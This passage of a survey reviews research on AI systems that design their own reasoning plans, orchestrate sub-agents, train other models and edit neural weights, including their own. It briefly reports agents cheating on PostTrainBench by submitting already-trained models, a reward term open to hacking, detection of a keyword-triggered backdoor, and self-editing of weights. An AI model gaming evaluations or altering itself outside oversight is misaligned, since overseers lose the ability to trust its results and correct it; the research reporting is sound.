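The model then fills in the same form for every problem of that kind, using one call per problem. It made a new plan for each problem only in mathematics.

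GPT-4 averaged 75% on 23 varied reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard with a plain chain of thought, and 81% when it followed plans it had made itself. Its score rose from 52% to 85% on a test of choosing actions based on what characters know and want, and from 71% to 73% on competition mathematics, a gain of four problems out of 200.

For mathematics, Zhou and colleagues also checked the plans made by Google's PaLM 2-L. A human expert could have solved 87.5% of the problems by following them, but the model got only about half right, mostly because it made calculation mistakes. Using a plan lowered GPT-4's score on multi-step arithmetic from 92% to 70%, presumably because working through the sum in order was already the right method.

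### One problem worked both ways

One BIG-Bench Hard task gives the drawing commands for a shape and asks for its name. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a model using plain chain of thought noted that the commands draw several lines and decided that the points don't form a regular shape. It then guessed that the shape had four sides and answered "kite", without ever listing the points.

The model's own plan for such problems had fields for what each command does, where each line starts and ends, whether the path is closed, and the final decision. Filling in the second field by hand gives:

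| Line | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (55.57, 80.69) | (57.38, 65.80) |
| 2 | (57.38, 65.80) | (48.90, 57.46) |
| 3 | (48.90, 57.46) | (45.58, 47.78) |
| 4 | (45.58, 47.78) | (53.25, 36.07) |
| 5 | (53.25, 36.07) | (66.29, 48.90) |
| 6 | (66.29, 48.90) | (78.69, 61.09) |
| 7 | (78.69, 61.09) | (55.57, 80.69) |

Each line starts where the last one ended, and line 7 ends where line 1 began, so the path is closed and has seven sides. The benchmark's answer is "heptagon". The plan helped because it made the model write out the coordinates before judging the shape.

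Lines 5 and 6 have nearly equal slopes, 0.984 and 0.983, so the plotted shape looks like a hexagon. The plan gets the expected answer because it counts lines, as the benchmark does. Over all the shape problems, GPT-4 scored 60% with its plan and 56% with a chain of thought, so the example makes the plan's advantage look larger than it was.

### Plans written as programs

Self-Discover's plan is a form that the model fills in from top to bottom. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), by researchers at the University of Washington, presents an agent called DOLORES, whose plan is instead a program that the model writes as it works.

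The researchers first define a small formal language for describing how people organise their reasoning. It has two ways of getting from a sentence to an answer. The associative interpreter A is a language model, which can tell that "the City by the Bay" means San Francisco. The formal interpreter E runs Python code, which is better at counting. A third function, m, turns a question x into code, and the code is correct if running it gives the true answer to x. The agent D is then

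D(x) = E(m(x)),

where the code m(x) may call A, and may also call D on a smaller question. The second kind of call makes the plan recursive, because each sub-question gets a plan of its own. In practice m is also a language model. It writes a few lines of code, sees the result and writes more, so the plan can change partway through.

To show the model what a good plan looks like, the researchers made up two or three tasks similar to those in each benchmark, put their own reasoning about them into words and translated it into 5 to 10 short examples for the prompt. One task asks which volleyball court in the City by the Bay has hosted the most matches that went to a tie-break. The example code uses one model call to identify the city from its nickname, then has the agent list the courts and find each court's scores. Ordinary code counts the 3–2 and 2–3 results and picks the court with the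 highest total.

The model has to write new code for new questions. One question asked what percentage of the dice rolls in long game transcripts were fours. Another agent searched the whole text for the digit 4 and answered 8%. DOLORES split the text into eight episodes, had a sub-agent count the rolls in each, and added up the results. It found 26 fours in 1,188 rolls, or 2%.

DOLORES beat four other agent designs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Its average relative gain over the best of them was 24.8%, but the scores are low. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, the score on questions about an invented world (PhantomWiki) rose from 0.252 to 0.369. On web research (DeepSearchQA) it rose from 0.230 to 0.241, a gain smaller than the standard error.

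### The plan, the computation or the examples

The researchers tested separately whether the gains came from the human examples or from extra computation. DOLORES used 12.9 times as many tokens as the other agents on average. For a fairer comparison, they ran the strongest rival on each benchmark 3 to 10 times, enough to match DOLORES's tokens, and took a majority vote. All these results are for Qwen3-32B:

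| Benchmark | DOLORES without examples | DOLORES with written principles instead | Best rival, one run | Best rival, majority vote | Full DOLORES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds (linked facts) | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.313 | 0.337 | 0.346 |
| PhantomWiki (invented world) | 0.113 | 0.080 | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.369 |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 0.139 | 0.117 | 0.155 | 0.159 | 0.241 |
| Oolong-real (long transcripts) | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.132 |

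Without the human examples, DOLORES did worse than the best rival on every benchmark, although it could still write code and call itself. Telling the model the principles behind good plans made its results slightly worse still. The researchers conclude that current models need people to work out how to break such tasks down, and that the models then follow the pattern.

Extra computation explains less of DOLORES's lead, but the evidence is uneven. On SynthWorlds, giving the rival three runs and a vote nearly closed the gap. On DeepSearchQA, the rival scored 0.230 in the main experiment and 0.155 in a rerun, so the size of DOLORES's lead depends heavily on which of the rival's runs is used. The rivals on DeepSearchQA and Oolong-real also used default prompts, while DOLORES had examples written for those benchmarks. The fairest comparison is on PhantomWiki, where the rival had ten worked examples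 and a vote over ten runs, and DOLORES still led by about 0.12. So the form of the plan probably helps, but only once people have shown a model of this size how to write one.

### Deciding what to compute next

Stronger models may need less teaching. In September 2026, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, tested a harness that relies mainly on written instructions, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. One part of the system, the controller, directs workers that do the task itself. A worker is a single model call or, for programming, a coding agent. The controller repeats four stages:

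1. **Assess:** It reads the workers' latest outputs and rewrites a short account of what the run has established.
2. **Propose:** It lists possible next steps. It doesn't see the remaining budget at this stage, so that it won't rule out expensive ideas too early.
3. **Evaluate:** It weighs each option against the remaining budget and chooses.
4. **Dispatch:** It writes the workers' instructions and picks which earlier outputs each of them will see, or submits an answer.

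For a proof with one doubtful lemma, the controller might have one worker check the lemma and another start over without seeing the first attempt. Full outputs stay in a store that the controller can search during the run.

This control takes at least four calls per cycle. Out of 100 calls, that leaves at most 20 for the work itself with one worker per cycle, or 60 with six workers.

The main comparison was with a "direct control" agent that had the same workers and the same nominal budget but chose each action in one call, with the whole history in view. Each cell gives the direct-control score followed by the four-stage score, in percent:

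| Model | Olympiad proofs | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Long reasoning chains | Rebuilding programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

All 12 differences favour the four stages, which would be unlikely if the stages had no effect, though several differences amount to only a few problems. In the last column, where an agent has to reproduce a program that it can run but not read, OpenAI's Codex scored 58.0% with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code scored 65.5% with Opus 4.8.

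The agents had equal call budgets but used different shares of them. On program rebuilding with GPT-5.5, the direct-control agent stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the four-stage agents used 89% or more. The instructions for the evaluate stage are to continue when in doubt, which may partly explain the difference. The number of calls doesn't fully explain the scores, because direct control with Opus 4.8 doubled its calls as the budget grew but gained only 2.6 points. With a budget of 400 calls, though, the four-stage agent with Opus 4.8 scored 56.6%, against 62.7% for direct control.

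Dahal and colleagues changed the stages, the short account and the access to stored work together, and they say they can't attribute the gain to any one change. One measurement suggests that separate assessment helps. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's workers rated their own proofs, their confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, compared with 88% for the controller's verdicts. But on chess problems the four-stage agents did worse than direct control. A sample of those runs suggests that extra checking sometimes led the agent to abandon a correct answer.

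### Teams that the model creates

A model can also build a structure by deciding when to hand work to copies of itself or to other models. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a main agent has only two tools, one that creates a sub-agent for a subtask and one that ends the run. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi Team trained a model to make these decisions.

The model being trained is the orchestrator. Its sub-agents run on frozen earlier versions of the model, so training changes only how it divides up the work. The reward is

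r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf.

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tends to do everything itself. With that term alone, the orchestrator could hack the reward by creating many useless sub-agents, so the second term rewards subtasks that the sub-agents finish. The last term scores the final result. Both λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

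The time limit also favours parallel work. It counts only the slowest sub-agent in each group:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main + maxᵢ S_sub,i).

If the orchestrator uses one step to launch three parallel sub-agents that take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the longest path is 31 steps, although all the agents together take 53. Splitting the longest job into two equal halves that run in parallel shortens the longest path to 16 steps.

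Kimi's launch announcement describes its swarm of up to 100 sub-agents as working "without any predefined subagents or workflow", which is true of each individual team. The model chooses how many sub-agents to create, when to create them and what each one does, and the training prompts do not include instructions to work in parallel. But people specified the tool for creating sub-agents, the rewards and the time limit. They also picked training tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, so the model learned how to divide work in a setting that already favored doing so.

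The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, and a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. But a single agent that cleared its history when the history grew too long scored 74.9%, so most of the gain seems to come from keeping each model's input short. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the swarm scored 79.0% against a single agent's 72.7% and was up to 4.5 times as fast. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) counts K2.5 as the only industrial system in its survey with publicly disclosed training of this kind, and notes that the published details aren't enough to reproduce it.

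K2.5 did much worse in an outside test, *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which had ten models direct sub-agents on eight kinds of task. It ran the most sub-agents at once but ranked ninth by average score, with 32.8 against 50.5 for GPT-5.4. The test gave it unfamiliar sub-agents and barred it from using tools itself, so the result is better evidence of how well its training transfers than of how it performs in Moonshot's own product. Across the models, the weakest step was combining the sub-agents' results, which becomes harder with more sub-agents.

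### Whether choosing counts as constructing

Self-Discover's model picks items from a list of 39, much like a search over a menu of network layers, but it also rewrites what it picks. For a task about matching brackets, PaLM 2-L wrote a plan that used a stack, a standard programming structure that is not on the list. In tests on four tasks, accuracy rose with each of the three steps, so selection alone did not produce the whole gain.

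DOLORES can write any plan that Python and model calls allow, a far larger range than Self-Discover's. But the evidence that it works out the structure itself is weaker than for Self-Discover, at least with Qwen3-32B, because its scores fell by 70% on average without the human examples. In Dahal and colleagues' system, the model constructed a reasoning structure for one problem within a control loop that people designed. People fixed the four stages, and the model decided which attempts to make, which to build on and when to stop.

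None of these plans changes how the system makes the next one. After a thousand problems, Self-Discover still uses the same three prompts, and DOLORES still uses a large number of tokens on each problem. If a run uses 50 calls to find out that an approach fails on a certain kind of problem, the next run may use another 50 to find out the same thing. One advantage of discarding each plan is that a bad lesson can't affect later problems.

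Some evidence suggests that keeping lessons helps. Gao and colleagues extracted skills, tricks and notes on each model's strengths from earlier runs and gave them to the orchestrator, which improved its results on several tasks. In *Learn Like Humans*, Hou, Gong and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's past mistakes by topic and type and permanently added advice about them to its prompt. This raised the older GPT-3.5's chain-of-thought scores on four benchmarks by 3.5 to 7.1 points. Unlike planning for a single problem, their method needs questions with known answers to learn from.

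## Reasoning changed through training

The advice that Hou and colleagues added to a model's prompt works only while it stays in the prompt. Training can put the same kind of lesson into the weights, where it affects every answer whether or not the prompt mentions it. Since about 2024, developers have used training to produce models that reason at length before answering, and some of those models have habits that nobody described to them.

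### Habits that grow from right answers

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 alongside the better-known DeepSeek-R1. The researchers started with a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. The prompt told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for following that format, but not for how it reasoned.

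For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the reward rᵢ of each attempt with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive A become more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every word of a right attempt gets pushed in the same direction, including phrases like "wait, let me check that". Suppose that attempts with a check in them are right 40% of the time and the others 20%. Checks then appear more often in rewarded attempts than in the rest, and over many thousands of problems checking becomes a habit.

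DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a 2024 competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers also grew steadily longer, and it more often revisited a step or switched approaches. DeepSeek-R1 is a less clear example of a model developing its own reasoning, because the researchers first trained it on a few thousand worked examples to make its reasoning easier to read.

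Two findings from 2025 suggest that models may not have invented self-correction and longer reasoning during training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Zichen Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's base model already wrote self-correcting phrases before any reinforcement learning. They also traced some of the growth in length to GRPO, which divides the training signal for each answer by its number of words. A wrong answer of 1,000 words therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per word that a wrong answer of 100 words gets, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers.

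Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues at Stanford used the same reinforcement learning to train two models of similar size, one Qwen and one Llama, on an arithmetic game. The Qwen model, which had checked its work and backtracked more often from the start, improved a lot, while the Llama model soon stalled. When the researchers first trained the Llama model on examples of these habits, it caught up, and examples with wrong answers worked about as well as those with correct answers. So the habits have to be present to some degree before the rewards can strengthen them.

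### New reasoning or better odds

Yang Yue and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, asked this as a general question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, as Kim and colleagues later did for harnesses. The trained models beat their base models at one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a trained model with 32 billion weights led its base model by about 9 percentage points at one attempt and trailed it by about 8 at 128 attempts.

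An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems. On average it solves 10 on the first attempt, and it solves nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Training might raise its chance to 60% on 80 of the problems and reduce it to zero on the other 20. The model would then solve 48 on the first attempt, on average, but could never solve more than 80, however many attempts it made. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made existing reasoning more reliable and narrowed its range.

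Guessing could account for some correct answers, but it doesn't explain the overall result. The answers in the high-school competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right one about 12% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems.

The more serious replies concern how the models were trained. In ProRL (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider mix of tasks. It solved problems that the starting model failed to solve, however many times it tried. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, so it wasn't a plain base model.

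Another limitation of GRPO is that it learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, because all the rewards are equal. Yiyou Sun and colleagues got round this in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) by giving partial credit early in training to programs that passed some of their tests. On families of programming problems that the starting model had never solved, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, and then accuracy jumped to almost perfect. What the model learned carried over to problems that recombined what it had practised, but poorly to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

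In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model some made-up operations on strings of letters, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that nested two of them. The model went on to solve some problems that nested more than two. Reinforcement learning on single operations did not have this effect.

These replies show that Yue and colleagues measured a property of particular training runs, not a limit on reinforcement learning in general. They probably described the typical run of early 2025 correctly. The later experiments mostly added new combinations of skills the model already had, and they needed human help, either partial credit or a carefully graded set of problems.

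### What changes inside the network

A few studies have looked for the habits in the network itself. Jake Ward and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They found a direction (a pattern across the numbers the network computes as it reads) that makes the model backtrack when they add it to those numbers. They had derived the direction from the base model, where adding it did not cause backtracking. Training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

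Constantin Venhoff and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They had a base model write the answer, but used a trained reasoning model to decide when to steer it toward a particular kind of step, such as checking, by adding a direction to its activations. This recovered up to 91% of the performance gap between the two models on mathematics problems without changing any weights, and it intervened on only 12% of tokens. This suggests that much of what training adds is the ability to choose when to use each kind of step. Niu and colleagues call this kind of training "learning to scale" because it teaches a model when to use more computation.

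Timing is still part of a reasoning architecture, just as adding a rule for when to run existing tests changes a program. But the internal evidence comes from fairly small models and easy problems, and it leaves open whether much longer training on harder problems builds something the base model lacks.

None of this makes the model the designer, but it contributes more than a network that a search picks from a list of candidates, because a new way of reasoning has to appear in the model's own output before training can reinforce it. Similarly, in sheepdog breeding the dogs vary in behaviour and the breeder decides which of them have puppies. Neither the model nor its trainers chose some features, such as the extra response length that comes from GRPO's division.

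### AI agents that run the training

An AI agent can also train another model. *PostTrainBench* (2026), by Ben Rank, Hardik Bhatnagar and colleagues, measures how well agents do post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. An agent has ten hours on one GPU to improve a small base model's score on a benchmark. It has internet access and chooses its own data and training method. The tasks combine four base models with seven benchmarks, including competition mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools.

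| Who did the post-training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent | 23.2 |
| The developers' own teams | 51.1 |

The best agent therefore closed a little over a third of the gap. The human comparison is the official instruction-following version of each model, which its developer made with far more time and computing than ten hours on one GPU. Those teams were also building general assistants, while the agent could train for a single benchmark. With that focus, agents sometimes beat the official version. On tool use, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Some agents also cheated, for example by submitting a model that someone else had already trained.

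These scores date from March 2026, and Anthropic alone has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, so current agents would probably do better. A higher score would still measure how well an agent trains a much smaller model, and training that model wouldn't make the agent better at training the next one.

A-Evolve-Training repeats the process on a larger scale, improving a model with 30 billion weights over four rounds. The gains were modest, and four rounds are too few to show whether they were compounding.

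In SEAL, a 2025 system by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT, the model helps direct its own training. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes the system's two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", notes that restate the passage or draw conclusions from it. For some tasks, the self-edit also sets the learning rate and number of training steps. An ordinary training algorithm then updates the model on those notes. In the outer loop, the system tests the updated model and trains it on the self-edits that led to better results, so the model gradually learns to write more useful ones.

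Qwen2.5-7B answered about 33% of questions about a passage it could no longer see, and training directly on the passage barely helped. According to Kazinform's *How MIT's new AI framework could rethink machine learning*, SEAL raised this to 47%, slightly better than training on notes written by the more powerful GPT-4.1. On a small selection of ARC puzzles, SEAL reached 72.5%, about four times the score of the same method without the outer loop.

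The last comparison makes SEAL more interesting than its scores alone would, because the outer loop makes the model better at proposing changes to itself. By the tests set out at the start, this counts as a change to part of the improvement procedure. People still set the loops, the update algorithm and the questions used to judge the model's notes. Repeated updates can also make the model forget what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

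### Editing the weights by hand

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a language model can change another network's weights without a training algorithm. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights, and asked it to make the smaller model better at mathematics.

*MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that Astra could inspect and edit the weights in a Python environment and run the small model on practice problems for up to 50 rounds, but could not compute gradients or run a training loop. Astra noticed that the small model kept repeating itself until it hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, which happened in 85 of its first 96 test answers. *Weight-Space Playground*, an online demonstration by TabbyML, shows the typical pattern, in which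 the model writes "wait, let me verify" over and over, unable to stop checking.

Astra traced the repetition to a direction that neurons in layers 15 and 19 were writing into the network's running state. Each neuron has a list of output weights w, which determines what it writes. Astra subtracted a multiple of the loop direction d from each list:

w′ = w − c·d.

It did this for 64 neurons in each of the two layers. With 1,024 output weights per neuron, that comes to 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

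| Measure | Before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics answers that ran out of space | 93 | 33.1 |

The sixfold gain on MATH-500 is real, but the model did not become six times better at mathematics. The share of answers that finished rose by about 60 points and accuracy rose by 40, which is what one would expect if the edit let the model complete solutions it could already produce. A control experiment in the same study supports this. Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and raised its score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a further analysis in which the Qwen gain shrank sharply under other sampling settings.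 Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a good human researcher could have done the same, which seems right, although an agent that can do it on request is still useful.

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write whole networks from scratch. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated this for a simplified version of the video game Breakout, and the networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the MIT study. Only 815 of the original network's 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two models independently translated it into Python programs that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions the researchers tried. Astra had evidently designed an ordinary program that predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then expressed it in weights.

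This is the clearest case so far of an AI system deliberately designing structure inside a network, but it works only for tasks that can be written as a program. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without giving it access to the images, its attempts averaged 50%. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit scored 82%, and a trained network of the same design scored 97%.

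Adding a skill to a language model is harder but possible. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an agent running Claude Code added new attention heads and neurons to a small open model for six specific reasoning tasks. Gates keep the additions at exactly zero on unrelated text, so the rest of the model behaves as before. The additions gave the model particular abilities but did not make it better in general. In *WeightBench* (2026), which tests agents on this kind of editing, no agent came close to a trained fix when asked to repair a language model. Agents were also bad at distinguishing impossible edits from difficult ones.

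### A model that edits its own weights

Astra was editing a model thousands of times smaller than itself. Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine colleagues at six American universities, reported that a model had edited its own weights. According to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights in each session, along with its graded answers to practice problems and a Python environment that blocked ordinary training. The model had at most 20 trial runs to check an edit before submitting or withdrawing it.

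In the main set of eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, with eight answers to each problem. Another gained 4.0 points, and the third gained 0.5, which was too small to distinguish from chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, which had no outside check before submission, an edit gained 1.1 points.

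So a model can sometimes improve its own weights, at least slightly, by reasoning about them. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains don't accumulate, and nobody has tested whether the edited model is a better editor. That would take another swap test, which should be feasible because a session takes a few hours on one GPU. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves.

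### Testing and undoing a change in the weights

When the Darwin Gödel Machine gave itself a new file editor, anyone could read the code and see what had changed. A change in a model's weights is a long list of numbers, and current models can't reliably work out its effect. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Reading the numbers without running any code, Astra picked the altered model in all 10 trials. When the alteration came from a little extra training at the end, it was right in 7 of 10, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour.

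Tests of how well models read weights also give misleadingly good results on familiar material. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, showed Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. The model correctly recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, the photographs that Zoph and Le used. But when Ahmed changed the order of the network's outputs, the model still named the classes in the standard order and got every pair it interpreted wrong, because it was partly remembering the dataset.

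Nobody can read a change to a model's weights, so developers have to test its effects, which are hard to confine. A new file editor matters only when the agent edits a file, whereas a changed weight may affect almost any answer. A mathematics test is therefore little help in judging whether the model has become worse at translation or more likely to lie. Even on the intended task, a passing result may hold only for the prompt wording tested. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) found that edits that worked with one wording did not carry over to others.

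A developer can undo a change made through training by restoring a saved copy of the old weights, but this also loses every later change. The developer can't easily remove one change and keep the later ones, because later training adjusts the same weights. Gated additions are an exception, since a developer can delete one without touching the others. Changes to a harness are also easier to separate. For example, a developer can remove the function that summarises old messages and keep the new file editor.

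Useful changes are also easy to lose by accident. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found that a single update from a standard training algorithm removed most of a hand-written network's success. A system that both edits and trains itself could erase its earlier improvements, with no sign of the loss until someone repeated the old tests.

The last difficulty is that a model that damages its own weights also damages the ability it would need to notice the fault and fix it. An agent that breaks its own harness does not have this problem, because the frozen model underneath is still as capable as before and can repair the code once something restarts it. Fan, Liu and their colleagues reduce the risk by starting every session from the original weights, and they recommend that a person approve each new version.

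## Who sets the goal and the test

Fan, Liu and their colleagues recommended that a person approve each new version of a model that edits its own weights. In most of the other systems, people decide much more. They choose the goal, the practice tasks, the measure of success and usually the rule for keeping changes. Some researchers think these human choices stop self-improvement from going further, and a few have begun to let the systems make them.

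### The argument for intrinsic metacognition

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking or learning. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that agents will need it to keep improving. Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. An agent that keeps improving needs knowledge of itself: what it can do, what a task demands and which ways of learning work.
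2. It needs to plan, which means choosing what to learn next and how.
3. It needs to evaluate its learning, so that it can drop a method that isn't working.
4. In current agents, people mostly supply all three in advance by fixing the pool of tasks, the learning method and the measure of progress.
5. A fixed prescription stops fitting when the tasks change or the agent becomes more capable.
6. Sustained and general improvement therefore requires the agent to do these things itself.

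They call the human-supplied version extrinsic metacognition and the agent's own version intrinsic. The difference is who makes the decisions during learning. If people program an agent to review its progress and pick its next task, its metacognition still counts as intrinsic, provided that the agent really does the picking.

Liu and van der Schaar draw their evidence from three older systems. STaR (2022) trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a right answer, and people decided nearly everything about the process. Voyager (2023) plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills, proposes its own next task and saves each new skill as code. It did better than versions with human-set guidance, including one with an expert-designed curriculum, but its method of learning a skill never changes. In Generative Agents (2023), simulated characters periodically draw general conclusions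 from their experiences, and those conclusions shape their later plans. Liu and van der Schaar think the more intrinsic systems developed more varied and novel abilities. They call this a preliminary observation, which is fair, since the three systems also differ in almost every other way.

### How the premises have held up

Someone or something probably has to do the work in the first three steps, but it is less clear that the agent must do it itself. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became much better at mathematics without assessing itself, and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) used a separate model to diagnose its failures.

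Agents are also still rather poor at judging themselves. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, they rarely kept track of how much time they had left. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an agent with no assigned task that decided to test its self-knowledge by predicting its own first action in the next cycle. The prediction was wrong, though this was one prediction by one agent. Liu and van der Schaar concede that language models misjudge their own abilities and sometimes the tools they have, but reply that people misjudge themselves too.

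But an agent may not need introspection to find its faults. One Hyperagents meta-agent counted its paper reviewer's answers and found that the reviewer had accepted 99% of papers. Evaluating an improvement procedure is harder. Feng and colleagues found that the outcome of a search was a poor guide to whether the search procedure had improved, and an agent that judges its own learning has the same noisy evidence.

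The fifth step has good support where the tasks change. The DGM scored 0.0 at predicting which papers a conference had accepted, until people rewrote the step that tells it what to improve. There is less evidence that a prescription also stops fitting when only the agent's ability changes. Liu and van der Schaar cite a 2024 finding that self-improvement loops work less well once a model gets better at producing answers than at checking them. Hyperagents also levelled off within a few hundred rounds on a fixed set of tasks. But AIDE² used the same test throughout and still accepted a rewrite at step 85 of 99, so a fixed test can remain useful for quite a while.

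The sixth step doesn't follow from the fifth, because people can revise a prescription that has stopped working. After people revised its prescription, the DGM did about as well as Hyperagents, which had worked out its own. The remaining argument is that people would have to keep making such revisions for every new domain and every more capable agent, and that this would eventually be the slowest part of the loop.

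### Self-editing without task scores

In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), an agent rewrites its own code without seeing any benchmark tasks or scores during the search. It instead reads records of earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, commands, errors and code changes.

1. The starting agent, adapted from the DGM's, edits a copy of itself under each of two instructions. The system keeps the records and throws away the edited code.
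2. Two lineages then start from the original agent. The "capability" lineage has to find something the agent can't do well and build a reusable tool for it. The "adaptive" lineage has to improve how the agent changes course when something fails.
3. In each generation, both agents read both of the previous generation's records, edit their own code and pass it on.
4. After ten generations, the researchers freeze the two final agents and test them.

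Apart from a check that the new agent still fits the required interface, nothing in this loop rejects a bad edit.

The agents had trouble reading long records, so they built tools to read them. In the GPT run, one lineage wrote a text search tool that limited its output, the other wrote a reader for session records, and a generation later each had copied the other's tool. In the DeepSeek run, one lineage's search tool cut the middle out of long lines, which sometimes hid the match. The other lineage read the record and centred the excerpt on the match. The first lineage then reproduced the fault, adopted the repair and checked that it worked.

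In each pair of models, a stronger one did the editing and a smaller one did the benchmark tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6: start | Capability | Adaptive | DeepSeek V4: start | Capability | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
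| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

The average of the two final agents beat the starting agent in all six settings, and the largest single gain was 10 tasks out of 89. Several other gains were one to four tasks, and one agent did worse by one task. Yang and colleagues ran one search for each pair of models, so it's unclear how often a search would turn out this well.

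They also ran two ordinary searches that scored each new version on ten SWE-bench tasks. On the other 110 tasks, these did about as well as SelfSearch or somewhat worse, and they cost more ($7.53 and $12.35 against $6.52 with GPT, $7.90 and $8.59 against $4.03 with DeepSeek). But ten tasks are hardly enough to distinguish a good edit from a useless one, because the standard error is about 13 percentage points for an agent that solves 80% of tasks. Although the comparison shows that a small, noisy test adds little, it does not show that tests are unnecessary.

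One ablation removed the session records, and another had the starting agent do all the editing. Each lowered the average score on SWE-bench Verified by two to four tasks out of 120. Both drops are in the expected direction, but they are too small to establish that either the records or the editor's own improvement matters.

Several of the first tools the agents added, such as those for replacing an exact piece of text and viewing a range of lines, were ones the DGM had found by testing on SWE-bench. Current models probably know from their training data what a good coding agent looks like, and that knowledge can replace a score for a while. The editing is also coding practice, so the method has the same advantage on coding benchmarks that the DGM had.

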